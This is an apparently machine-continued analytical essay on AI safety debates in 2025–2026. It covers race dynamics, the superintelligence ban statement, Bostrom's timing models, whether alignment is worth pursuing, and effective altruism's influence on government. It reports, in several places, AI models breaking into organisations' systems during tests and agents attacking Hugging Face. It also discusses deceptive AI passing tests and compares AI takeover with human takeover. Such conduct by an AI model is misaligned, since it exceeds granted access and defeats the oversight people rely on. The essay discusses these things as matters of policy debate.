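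### Would the race have happened anyway?

The critics Timnit Gebru and Oliver Habryka disagree about much else, but both think that ideas about AI safety helped create the race. The moral case for building could have done this by giving researchers and donors a good reason to join work they would otherwise have considered reckless. The companies argue that other people would have built similar systems at about the same time, with less care, so the world is safer because these companies exist.

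Both accounts fit the public record. OpenAI's founding drew Musk and Open Philanthropy into funding a competitor to Google, and disagreements at OpenAI led to more competitors. But large technology companies had commercial reasons to develop AI, and nobody has shown how much later current systems would have arrived without the safety-minded founders.

The defence is stronger for Anthropic than for OpenAI, because by 2021 there was already a race to join. Amodei can also point out that, within days of Anthropic committing to accept embedded evaluators, OpenAI promised to do the same. That is how a race to the top should work, though promising outsiders lasting access is much easier than giving it. Anthropic's greater care is also questionable. Three of its Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations during security tests, after a configuration error gave them internet access.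 Amodei considers such incidents less severe than OpenAI's, but they show that a company with good intentions can still lose control of its models.

Internal records could show whether the safety-minded companies made others hurry. If Google's managers brought forward training runs or releases because of OpenAI, and OpenAI's did so because of Anthropic, the charge would be much stronger. The defence would be much stronger if their plans barely changed. Competitors' public statements are less useful, since a company may blame a rival for a decision it had already made.

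Researchers could also ask the companies' early employees and investors what they would otherwise have done. Someone who would otherwise have joined Google added little to the race by joining Anthropic, while someone who left a university only because the company promised to be careful added more. People may misremember their motives or flatter themselves, so job offers and letters from the time would be better evidence than interviews.

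To test the "race to the top" argument, a researcher would need to record when each company adopted each safety practice, then compare the practices Anthropic promoted with similar ones it didn't. If both kinds spread at the same speed, Anthropic probably had little influence. If the practices it promoted spread faster, it may have reduced the risk from its rivals. That reduction would still have to outweigh any risk added by faster AI development.

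Amodei claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Embedded evaluators could check this by recording every time safety and commercial interests conflict, including when the company chooses to go ahead. He also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. Outsiders can't test that promise until the company specifies what evidence would change its mind. The pledge it dropped in February was the closest it had come to doing so.

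## The 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence

The two main texts of the campaign to ban superintelligence, a book from September 2025 and a public statement from October 2025, were already out when Dario Amodei rejected a ban in autumn 2026. Neither relies on Nick Bostrom's 10³⁸ future lives. Supporters of a ban can make their moral case by counting only people who are alive now, and parts of that case don't depend on counting people.

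### The book

Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote the book with Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argue roughly as follows:

1. Developers grow AI systems through training instead of designing them part by part, so they don't choose what a system ends up wanting.
2. A sufficiently intelligent system will develop goals of its own, and these will bring it into conflict with people.
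3. A superintelligence would win that conflict easily.
4. So if anyone builds one, everyone dies.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider human extinction the default outcome of building superintelligence, not a remote worst case, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). A sympathetic *Book Review* on LessWrong notes that the title's claim is limited to "anything like present conditions" and anything close to current techniques. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore leave open whether superintelligence could be built later. They want a treaty of unlimited duration, but in online material accompanying the book they suggest that genetically engineered geniuses might eventually help humanity build it safely.

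If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that superintelligence would kill everyone alive today, even someone who gives no weight to future generations has an overwhelming reason to want a ban. The book's case therefore rests almost entirely on premise 2 of the six-step argument, that people may not be able to control very capable AI.

The harshest criticism concerns that premise. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes the book as vague, with a "completely abstract argument". The reviewer had hoped to learn how modern AI systems work, why more advanced ones would be dangerous and why current safety work is likely to fail. Some abstraction is unavoidable, since nobody has a superintelligence to examine. But it is easier to show by abstract argument that a disaster is possible than that it is nearly certain, and the book's title expresses near certainty.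 The sympathetic reviewer would add "probably" before "dies". That hardly weakens the case for a ban, because a 60% chance of killing everyone still means 4.8 billion expected deaths.

Others worry about the tone. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* describes "incrementalists", who think moderate language keeps academics, companies and governments willing to listen. The institute replies that the public is tired of cautious messages and might "rise up against AI" if somebody put the case plainly. Alexander notes that each side believes its sincere opinion is also the better publicity. In the 2025 test of campaign messages, extinction came last in every demographic group, which is some evidence against the institute's view.

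### A ban with two conditions

The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter of 2023, published the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025. Signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until two conditions hold:

1. There is broad scientific consensus that developers will build it "safely and controllably".
2. There is "strong public buy-in".

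The ban would cover only superintelligence, not existing chatbots or narrower tools. Unlike the pause requested in 2023, it has no end date and could last for decades.

Prince Harry, Meghan, Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, signed the call, according to Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). By July 2026 it had 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. The preamble gives such different people many reasons to sign: economic obsolescence; the loss of freedom, dignity and control; risks to national security; and extinction.

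The conditions are vague enough to suit a broad coalition, but a legislator would have trouble turning them into law. The statement doesn't specify who decides when scientists agree. A few prominent dissenters could keep the ban in place for ever, or a government could declare a consensus after consulting only scientists who work for AI companies. "Buy-in" could mean a referendum, a vote in parliament or a favourable opinion poll, and it is unclear which countries would have to agree.

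The second condition is the more original one, because it applies even if scientists are satisfied. In Future of Life Institute's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the organisers complain that companies are proceeding without "broad public consent". TheZvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports their polling, in which 64% agreed with the statement and 5% supported the status quo. The gap is so wide that different wording would probably not reverse it. But the polling comes from campaigners for a ban, and agreeing with a statement doesn't show what people would give up to get one.

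### Three reasons to prohibit it

People who want a ban can appeal to the lives it would save, to a right not to be exposed to a lethal risk, or to democratic control. These arguments overlap, but evidence about the size of the danger affects each one differently.

**Saving present lives** is an expected-value argument. Assume that superintelligence has a 5% chance of killing all 8 billion people alive today:

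0.05 × 8 billion = 400 million expected deaths

This calculation excludes future generations, and 400 million deaths is more than six times the number of people who now die each year from all causes. However, the result is proportional to the assumed probability.

| Assumed chance of killing everyone | Expected deaths |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion |
| 5% | 400 million |
| 0.1% | 8 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 8,000 |

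Even a perfect ban could save no more lives than these figures. In expectation, a ban that lowers the risk from 5% to 4% saves 80 million lives, while one that drives the work into secret laboratories and raises the risk to 6% leads to 80 million more deaths.

**The right not to have a lethal risk imposed** depends much less on the exact size of the risk. A surgeon may not operate on a competent patient who refuses, even if the operation would probably extend her life. Similarly, a company may have no right to expose people to a serious chance of death for benefits they haven't asked for, whether that chance is 5% or 0.5%. The argument still needs some threshold, since every driver and airline imposes small risks on strangers. If Huw Price's suggested threshold of 1 in 10 million is about right, a 5% risk is 500,000 times too high.

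A strict version of this right would require unanimous consent, which eight billion people will never give to anything, so it would permanently prohibit superintelligence, along with much else. The statement's second condition is less strict and would allow a majority to accept the risk on behalf of everyone who objects.

**Democratic control** concerns who decides. Even a perfectly safe superintelligence could make most human work pointless, and people may reasonably want a say before a few companies bring that about. But if most voters accepted a 5% risk in return for cures and prosperity, a defender of democratic control might have to allow it, while a defender of the right would not. A vote in the United States would also leave out most of the people at risk.

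### The case that AI is normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the ban's premises. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed societies over decades while people remained in charge. They accept that capabilities will keep improving but deny that this leads to a superintelligence that people cannot control.

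"AI as Normal Technology" separates progress in AI methods, such as language models, from the applications that companies build with them and from people's adoption of those applications. Different factors limit the speed of each stage. Factories gained little from electricity for almost 40 years, because owners first had to redesign buildings and reorganise work. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Adoption has grown since, so these numbers are better evidence of a lag than of how long it will last.

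Narayanan and Kapoor also think the word "intelligence" obscures what matters, which is power, or the ability to change one's surroundings. People can limit even a capable system's power by restricting its access to sensitive tools, monitoring it, making its actions reversible and installing circuit breakers that stop it automatically. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to defeat such measures. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that an AI system won't be meaningfully more capable than people working with AI, except in the relatively few tasks where human limits such as speed matter a great deal.

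They use Bostrom's paperclip machine to explain why they call catastrophic misalignment "speculative". A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips. Its owner would then switch it off and redesign it, long before anybody let it run a factory. Companies give a system important work only after it has proved reliable at less important work.

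The usual objection is that a deceptive system might pass every early test and misbehave later. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem, and point out that testers can examine a system's internals and use other AI systems to help. That is a reasonable hope, but the tests must be good enough to catch a system that is trying to pass them. The break-ins by Claude models raise a different problem, because testing is supposed to prevent harm and in those cases it caused some. But the damage was limited, and stronger defences at the organisations, the kind of precaution Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, might have prevented it.

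Like AlgorithmWatch, Narayanan and Kapoor also distrust the probabilities behind figures such as the 400 million expected deaths. These probabilities reflect personal judgement and often differ by orders of magnitude, and the table above shows how much those differences matter. But not knowing the probability also makes it hard to be confident that the risk is negligible, and they don't claim to be certain. They call a risk speculative if it may turn out to be zero when people learn more, like the 2% chance astronomers briefly gave an asteroid of hitting the Earth in 2032.

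Narayanan and Kapoor's moral objection applies the argument about consent to the state. In a liberal democracy, they argue, the state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. The state therefore needs a justification for stopping the builder, just as the builder needs one for exposing everyone else to danger. Governments already restrict medicines and aircraft before anyone is hurt, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept such rules. The disagreement is over whether the evidence about superintelligence is good enough to justify similar treatment.

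Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, meaning steps that limit the damage when something goes wrong, instead of "nonproliferation", their term for restricting who may build powerful AI. For example, a company can defend against AI-written phishing emails by improving its spam filters and training its staff, whatever model the attacker uses. Governments can guard against engineered diseases by screening orders for dangerous genetic material and controlling laboratory equipment. Narayanan and Kapoor would also fund research on risks, protect whistleblowers and require companies to report accidents. They think these measures would help whether or not AI turns out to be a normal technology.

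They argue that nonproliferation would be nearly impossible to enforce, because the knowledge is widespread and the cost of a given capability keeps falling. They also argue that it would concentrate AI in a few companies, so that a flaw in one model could affect every product built on it and safety researchers outside those companies would lose access.

They also favour open models and competition, which conflicts directly with a ban, and they acknowledge that both could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend proceeding cautiously and being ready to change course. This is sensible if there will be time to notice a mistake, but developers can't withdraw every copy of an open model they have already published.

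Resilience also needs many more people to act than a ban does. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a later essay in the series, admits that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience because restricting AI companies is easier than improving ordinary policymaking. As Downes summarises it, Kapoor's objection in the essay is that extraordinary measures respond to harms nobody has demonstrated, restrict people who aren't directly responsible for those harms, and bypass the normal processes of government. But the essay warns that if governments don't build resilience, events may force them into harsher and less effective measures.

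*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI comparable to earlier technologies. The reply is right that gradual early effects don't guarantee gradual later ones. Its author still thinks Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about policy, though for a reason they wouldn't give. The author thinks AI is so unusual that the West can't risk slowing down its own defences.

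### What delay costs people alive now

In 2003, Bostrom argued that safety was worth almost any delay. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he considers what follows if only existing people matter. He answers Yudkowsky and Soares that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies" too, since about 170,000 people die every day. Superintelligence might cure their diseases and even reverse ageing. He therefore rejects the common comparison of building it to Russian roulette and compares it instead to risky heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die.

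His simplest model has two options, launching superintelligence now or never. Without it, the average person has 40 years left. With it, everyone keeps the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, around 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 97.1%

The limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence adds only 20 years to the average life, the limit falls to 33.3%. It also falls if people care less about the distant future. Someone who values each year 3% less than the year before counts a life expectancy of 1,400 years as about 33 years and one of 40 years as about 18, which lowers the limit to 44%.

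Launching now may still be worse than launching later. In Bostrom's second model, safety research reduces the risk by a fixed percentage each year, while 1 in 40 people die of other causes each year. The best time to launch is when another year of research would save fewer people than would die of other causes that year. The table gives some of the delays he calculates, without the 3% discount.

| Yearly reduction in risk | If risk starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
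|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | no delay | no delay | no delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | no delay | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays are best when the initial risk is high and research makes steady but unspectacular progress. If progress is very fast, the risk soon becomes small, and if it is very slow, waiting achieves little.

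If the starting risk is 5%, a 10% reduction over a year lowers it to 4.5%, preventing 40 million expected deaths. In the model, about 200 million people die of ordinary causes during that year, roughly three times the real figure of 62 million (170,000 a day). The model overstates deaths because it gives everyone the same yearly chance of dying, whereas most deaths come in old age. With the real death rate, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by about 15%, rather than nearly 50% as in the model. Launching immediately is still better in this example, but by much less. The model's inflated death rate is a good reason to follow Bostrom's advice not to fixate on specific numbers.

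In his 2003 paper, cutting existential risk by one percentage point was worth a delay of more than 10 million years. But if only the 8 billion people alive now count, the same cut saves 80 million of them, roughly the number who die in 15 months at the corrected death rate. Campaigners who leave out future generations avoid a controversial premise, but they lose the strongest reason for a long delay.

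All of this assumes that superintelligence would prevent most ordinary deaths. A lag before treatments arrived wouldn't change the harm from delay much, because launching a year later would also bring the treatments a year later. But if superintelligence prevented only half of ordinary deaths, reducing extinction risk by one percentage point would justify about two and a half years of delay. Anyone who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that superintelligence is an incoherent idea has little reason to expect it to bring either extinction or lives of 1,400 years.

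Yudkowsky and Soares could accept much of the model and still want a ban. With a starting risk of 99%, the best policy under the model is never to launch if safety research makes no progress, and to wait about 16 years if the risk falls by 10% a year. Their main disagreement with Bostrom's conclusion would then be about how likely disaster is and how quickly anyone can reduce that risk.

### Fast to AGI, then a pause

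In a more detailed model, safety research speeds up once AGI exists, because researchers can study the real system and use it in their work. Bostrom expects a few months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, before the easy problems run out. Under these assumptions, it is often best to reach AGI quickly and then wait months or a few years before releasing it widely, a policy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

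The policy still accepts considerable danger. In one version of the model without this late burst of progress, people discount the future by 3% a year, are mildly averse to risk and expect life to be twice as good after AGI. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, they launch when it reaches 20.6%, which means more than 1.6 billion expected deaths.

Bostrom draws no firm policy conclusions, partly because a pause may go wrong in practice. It could come too early, move development into secret military programmes or turn into a permanent ban. Chips and algorithms might also keep improving during it, and AI would advance abruptly when the pause ended. He is more comfortable with a leading company using its lead to pause for extra precautions, because that pause would end when a rival caught up. But the pause would be short, since companies' leads are now only a few months long.

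These reservations did not persuade the mathematician Olle Häggström. In *Full Speed Ahead*, he calls the paper an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. The paper's model gives his description some support. In one scenario, AGI would take 20 years by default and the initial risk is 20%. If people can choose how quickly to develop it, the best choice in the model is to launch 18.7 years earlier than they otherwise would.

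Critics commenting on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong object to its use of a person-affecting moral view. One compares ignoring future people to the outlook of a sociopath who will kill anyone to reach a goal, and argues that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have gambled humanity's survival on slim hopes of immortality. Another says that existing people want more than long lives, including happy children and a world that doesn't end. Bostrom replies that he isn't claiming the person-affecting view is correct, only that it may be one part of a more plausible ethics and is worth examining separately. He adds that governments come closer to serving their current citizens than to serving all possible future people equally.

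That defends his choice of subject, but his paper sometimes goes further. In the PDF he writes that it becomes "clear" that individual life expectancy is higher if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon, while in the version posted for discussion he writes "plausible". "Plausible" fits better because the answer changes so much with the assumed risk and benefits.

The objection about consent is harder to answer. A commenter complains that the surgery comparison leaves the decision to a planner who ignores what the patient wants. Bostrom replies that his analysis can inform whoever makes the choice, just as a doctor's advice can inform a patient. But a patient who accepts surgery risks only her own life, whereas launching superintelligence would expose everyone to the same danger, even though people who are old, ill or poor generally have more to gain from an early launch than the young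 and healthy.

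## Doubts among supporters about the value of alignment and the language of morality

If alignment researchers succeed, a superintelligence will do what its controllers intend. Whether that is good depends on the controllers, and some supporters of alignment aren't sure it would be good. Others in the same communities are arguing about whether to keep giving moral reasons for the work in public.

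### From obedient AI to a good outcome

In the six-step argument, losing control of AI is a disaster, but keeping control is better only if people use AI better than a misaligned system would act by itself. Some definitions of alignment guarantee this by including good values. On those definitions, building an obedient system solves only part of the problem.

An AI system could follow its user's instructions, the values people actually hold, or the values they would hold if they knew more and had thought harder. Companies have the strongest incentive to build systems that follow instructions. Developers can collect thousands of examples of well-drafted contracts, but they have no examples of a perfectly just society. Customers also want an assistant that works for them, so a system devoted to all sentient life would be hard to sell.

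AI of that kind would mostly make people richer, and people spend most of their money on themselves, their families and their friends. In 2019, gifts and charity made up about 3% of a typical American household's spending, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Selfish spending makes people happy, so this is mainly a problem when it harms others. Optimists reply that selfish wants have limits, and that very rich people would have plenty left over for moral aims. But people today are far richer than their ancestors, and it isn't obvious that they give away a larger share.

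### Would a human dictator be worse than an AI?

A dictator with an obedient superintelligence is a much more serious problem than selfish consumers. *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Davidson, 2025) compares the disaster of AI seizing power with that of a person or small group using AI to seize it.

Davidson expects a typical AI to meet human moral standards better than a typical person, because evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty, whereas developers reward AI systems for seeming kind and honest and can monitor them far more closely than society monitors anyone. But an AI that takes over is one whose training has at least partly failed, and a person who takes over is probably more ruthless than most. He thinks a human ruler is also more likely than an AI to act out of revenge or sadism, and to make catastrophic mistakes. He leans towards thinking that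 an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one.

He calls this a rough note and gives several reasons to doubt it. People know much less about the values of future AI than about human values. Future systems may learn mostly from automated tasks that reward results, with little training in kindness. And a ruler who already has everything has less reason to mistreat people. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* recalls that several people had considered the question and concluded that human takeover was probably better.

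Davidson wrote in January 2025 and relied heavily on how pleasant AI models were at the time. The later attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents suggests that pleasantness in conversation is a poor predictor of behaviour on long tasks. This objection does not affect his warning about human rulers, because an AI that reliably obeys whoever controls it will also obey a tyrant, unless its developers have trained it to refuse.

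### Animals and digital minds

Even a democracy full of decent people could treat animals and machines terribly. Many people who eat meat dislike the suffering it causes, but not enough to stop. So far, growing wealth and better technology have brought more factory farming, but also more concern about it.

In March 2026, during the EA Forum's *AGI & Animals Debate Week*, effective altruists debated whether AGI that goes well for people will also go well for animals. Eckerström Liedholm, a researcher at the charity Wild Animal Initiative, put the chance at about 30%, mainly because he thought an aligned AI would probably follow something close to current human values, which permit enormous suffering. Another participant put the chance at about 70%, but thought this left too much doubt to justify neglecting animals. Others thought the question was unanswerable.

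Tremlett (2026), in *AGI & Animals*, invited people to explain their votes. Those who were hopeful expected a superintelligence to help people improve their values, or to make substitutes for animal products so cheap that factory farming would collapse. Cheap substitutes would still have to overcome resistance from regulators, farmers and people who want real meat. A superintelligence that only follows instructions might also never bring up animal welfare.

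Some of the disagreement arises because people read the statement in two ways. The techniques that make AI obey people may do nothing for animals. But a world in which AI has gone well for people may also have unusually wise institutions, which would probably treat animals better. The second reading is more encouraging, but a donor can't use it to decide what to fund, because somebody still has to create those institutions.

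The stakes could be even larger for digital minds. MacAskill said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that AI companies have no picture of a good society in which people live alongside trillions of AI beings, and that as a moral philosopher he has "no clue" what it would look like. If the ability to suffer made AI systems more productive or cheaper to train, their owners would have a financial reason to let them suffer. Nobody knows whether it will have either effect, or whether machines can suffer at all.

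This affects Bostrom's argument from the size of the future, because if most of his 10³⁸ simulated minds were miserable, that future would be a catastrophe on the same scale.

### Why control might still come first

Advocates have a good reply to these objections, which is that people who can't control AI can't make it treat animals well or stop it from mistreating digital minds. Solving alignment is therefore a precondition for solving these other problems. Human values also change. People once defended slavery, and future generations may be as ashamed of factory farms as people are of slavery today. A misaligned superintelligence could permanently prevent such corrections.

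An invented example shows how much this matters. Let a misaligned takeover be worth 0, a good aligned future 100, and an aligned future full of suffering −100. If 60% of aligned futures turn out badly, alignment looks harmful:

0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 100 = −20

Now suppose later generations correct a third of the bad futures. Then 60% of aligned futures end well and 40% end badly, and the result becomes +20. With these numbers, alignment is worth having if later generations correct more than one in six bad futures.

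They can do so only if they are still free to change course. A dictator with obedient AI could block reform almost as thoroughly as a misaligned machine, so the reply supports alignment most strongly when power remains divided. The example also depends on giving a misaligned takeover a value of 0. The case for alignment is stronger if the machines would create suffering of their own, and weaker if Davidson is right that they might have decent values.

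Another possible solution is to build AI that cares about more than its instructions. In March 2026, MacAskill and Davidson published "AI should (sometimes) be proactively prosocial", which is listed on the *William MacAskill* page of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to superintelligence. An AI with some moral character might refuse to help a dictator. But the more it acts on its own judgement, the more its developers need to be right about what they have taught it.

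### MacAskill's third way

MacAskill thinks these gaps should change what effective altruists do. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (MacAskill, 2025) describes two attitudes he had met inside the movement. Some members thought effective altruism had done its job by finding AI safety early and could now fade away. Others wanted to return to global health and animal welfare.

He proposes a third option, in which the movement works to make the whole transition to a world with AGI go well. This would include work on AI welfare, AI character, the governance of space and the danger that somebody uses AI to stage a coup. About 15% of the movement's members would work mainly on causes outside its traditional list, rising to 30% or more. The movement would also continue its work on AI safety, global health and its other existing causes.

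MacAskill's case depends on the other areas being neglected. AI safety has fellowships that train newcomers, and he says a technical researcher can start at some companies on about $1 million a year, including shares. The other areas offer much less money and almost no such training. Few organisations in them are ready to employ anyone, so he expects most people to follow other careers for now and switch later.

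MacAskill concedes that his argument may look very weak to somebody who thinks an AI takeover is highly likely. Suppose a misaligned future is worth 0 and aligned futures are worth 40 on average. Raising the chance of alignment by one percentage point then adds 0.4, whatever the initial chance. Making aligned futures one point better adds 0.9 if the chance of alignment is 90%, but only 0.1 if it is 10%. Someone who expects takeover should therefore usually work on preventing it, unless improving aligned futures is much easier. MacAskill says he has spoken to people who are more worried about takeover than he is but still agree, to varying degrees, that the neglected areas matter.

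### The case for dropping the name

The movement's members also disagree about how openly to identify with it. In June 2022, before FTX collapsed, Claire Zabel advised people recruiting for work on existential risk to talk more about the risk and transformative technology, and less about effective altruism and longtermism. MacAskill quotes her advice and thinks it may have been right at the time, but he thinks the movement has since gone too far in that direction.

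Reardon, who has worked as a careers adviser at 80,000 Hours, explained in March 2026 why the change was reasonable. A small group of students can ask new members to give away a tenth of their income and debate moral philosophy, but an organisation that needs an accountant can't reasonably ask for either. As concern about AI became more common, recruiters no longer had to begin with the drowning child and work through animal welfare and nuclear war before reaching AI. Philosophy also produces disagreements and splinter groups, which can embarrass everyone connected with them.

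Neutral language also makes wider alliances possible, as the 22-word statement on extinction showed. The label "effective altruist" is now associated with FTX, billionaire donors and a concern for animals and machine minds that politicians ridicule. A legislator can agree that AI companies should report accidents without taking a position on any of these.

Leaving them out isn't dishonest either when concern for people alive today is reason enough. The omission becomes misleading when an advocate's real priorities depend on a premise the audience hasn't heard, or when an organisation denies a connection that anyone can look up. Anthropic's leaders have faced this problem when distancing the company from the movement.

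MacAskill complains that since FTX the movement's core has adopted a "PR mentality", asking what is good for the brand before what is true. He thinks this hasn't worked. The left already dislikes the movement's billionaires, the right dislikes its support for SB 1047, and much of the technology industry blames it for Altman's dismissal. If the movement will be controversial anyway, its members lose little by speaking plainly. This argument applies better to the movement than to a policy organisation, which can still get meetings by keeping its distance from the movement.

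### What goes missing with the reasons

*The Soul of EA is in Trouble* warns that organisations which grew out of effective altruism are dropping its moral ideas along with its name. The essay opens with a retreat of about 25 people, held by a group that had taken a neutral name. Only three or four were vegetarian, when the author would once have expected about 70%, and after a talk on donating part of one's salary, attendees asked whether charities work at all. The author admits fictionalising the retreat, so it illustrates the worry but is poor evidence for it. One reader objected that vegetarianism is a strange test for a movement devoted to cost-effectiveness.

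The example of BlueDot, which runs introductory courses on AI safety, is more useful because outsiders can check it. According to the essay, a summary of AI risks in its curriculum covered discrimination, copyright and the exploitation of workers before reaching the "real risks". The author had met people who finished the course and seemed unaware that anyone worried about existential risk. Timnit Gebru would presumably say that the exploitation of workers is no less real a problem, and might see the curriculum as an improvement. But if the course's founders believe that extinction matters most, they should tell students so and explain why, so that students can disagree.

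People who understand the reasons for a policy are better able to notice when it no longer serves those reasons. Someone who knows only that the job is to prevent an AI takeover has little guidance on whether an AI system should have rights, or whether it would be good for the United States to win the race to AGI. A think tank may moderate its views to gain influence that it intends to use later against existential risk. By then it may have hired people who never shared that goal, and have influence but little commitment to reducing the risk.

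Moral language may also help people resist money and status. MacAskill cites Daniel Kokotajlo, who gave up a large part of his family's wealth to speak freely about AI. Reardon adds that the most impressive people he knows in the field usually began by asking how to do good and later settled on AI. That pattern may mainly reflect when they joined, since there were few other routes in at the time. Reardon also has a stake in the question, because he is starting a project to revive effective altruist communities.

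FTX is the obvious counterexample, since it displayed its connection with the movement more proudly than almost any other company, and Reardon himself thinks it used morality as a licence for its behaviour. Reviving the name wouldn't necessarily revive the habit of questioning either. hbesceli (2026), a supporter of the movement, worries in *My disagreements with CEA's approach to stewarding EA* that the movement has become more ideological and less truth-seeking. A commenter on Reardon's post doubts that a community can value its methods above its conclusions while treating AI safety as a settled conclusion. The commenter, who doesn't work on AI, says that people like them, who are well placed to notice a mistake, now get less out of taking part.

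An organisation can drop the name and still publish its reasons. It could state whose welfare it counts, how much weight it gives to future people, and what evidence would make it move its money elsewhere, without requiring every employee to agree. Publishing this would probably lose it some allies, including a few who had assumed it cared only about people alive today.

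## Effective altruism and government, 2022 to 2026

By 2026, people in the effective altruism movement had been trying to influence governments for years, through an election campaign, paid policy fellowships and advice to officials. Much of this was public, but critics often claimed the movement had more influence than they could show. When an organisation keeps quiet about its ties to the movement, opponents can present those ties as a secret they have uncovered, as Trump administration officials and their allies did on a large scale that year.

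### A candidate, some fellows and a summit

In 2022 Carrick Flynn, who had worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, ran for Congress in a new Oregon district. He talked mainly about preventing pandemics, not AI. Protect Our Future, a political action committee funded by Sam Bankman-Fried, spent more than $10 million supporting him, an unusually large sum for a primary. Bankman-Fried was then planning to give away up to $1 billion by the end of the year, according to MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism, where the far future counts a lot more* (2022). Flynn came second with around 13,000 votes, about 18% of the total and half the winner's share.

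The committee had to report its donor and its spending to the Federal Election Commission, so both were on the public record. Rival candidates also suspected a deal between Bankman-Fried and House Majority PAC, which is close to the Democratic leaders in the House. The PAC spent about $1 million on Flynn in the same spring that Bankman-Fried gave it $6 million. The timing is consistent with a deal, but nobody has proved one. Flynn lost, so the money bought no influence over legislation through him.

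In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon of Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was the main funder of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which paid AI specialists to work in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. With some effort, readers could have worked this out from the grants Open Philanthropy listed online and the fellows Horizon named. The reporting established that people paid with the movement's money were working for legislators who were considering AI laws. Critics inferred that the fellows steered those legislators towards future catastrophes and away from present harms. Horizon said its funders had no part in choosing or placing fellows. Congress has taken similar fellows from scientific societies since the 1970s. Showing that Horizon's fellows changed a bill would require comparing drafts from before and after they arrived.

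The evidence is stronger for RAND, a think tank that received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023. That December, Politico reported that RAND staff had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI, which required companies to report on their most powerful models. This is real influence, but it is less clear whether the money affected RAND's advice, because its chief executive, Jason Matheny, had worried about catastrophic risks long before the grants. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office.

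Britain held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including the Trades Union Congress, called the summit a "missed opportunity" and said it had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI. The government's published guest list partly supports this complaint. It included Open Philanthropy and the Centre for the Governance of AI, which Open Philanthropy funds, but no trade union. However, it also included the AI Now Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, both known for their work on present harms.

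The government focused the summit on the risks of the most advanced models, including the danger of losing control of them. The movement's donors would have welcomed this, but ministers may have had other reasons, such as attracting AI companies to Britain and responding to that spring's publicity about the risk of extinction from AI. Officials' emails and early drafts of the agenda might show which reason mattered most, but the guest list can't.

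### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's AI adviser, blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", a $1 billion network backed by effective altruist billionaires, according to *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) in Fortune. He relied on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of groups that want strict AI regulation or a moratorium. She traced much of their money to a few donors and named Open Philanthropy as by far the largest.

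The total is plausible, but Weiss-Blatt's figure covers all efforts to study or reduce existential risk from AI. Sacks treated the money as the budget of a propaganda campaign, although part of it paid for alignment research, including some at AI companies.

He also cited polling in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. Earlier results weaken his explanation. In an Ipsos survey published in January 2022 and reported in Stanford University's AI Index, 78% of respondents in China and 35% in the United States agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks. The gap predated ChatGPT and much of the spending, and Americans became slightly more positive during the spending. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Fortune that most people worry about cheating, bias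 and lost jobs, not the dangers the billionaires talk about.

The Pentagon's quarrel with effective altruism grew out of a dispute with Anthropic. Peter Singer recounts in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz* that in February 2026 the company refused to drop its limits on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that operate without human involvement. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, accused it of using the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism to "strong arm" the military. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, quotes him alongside remarks that other officials made seven months later, in September.

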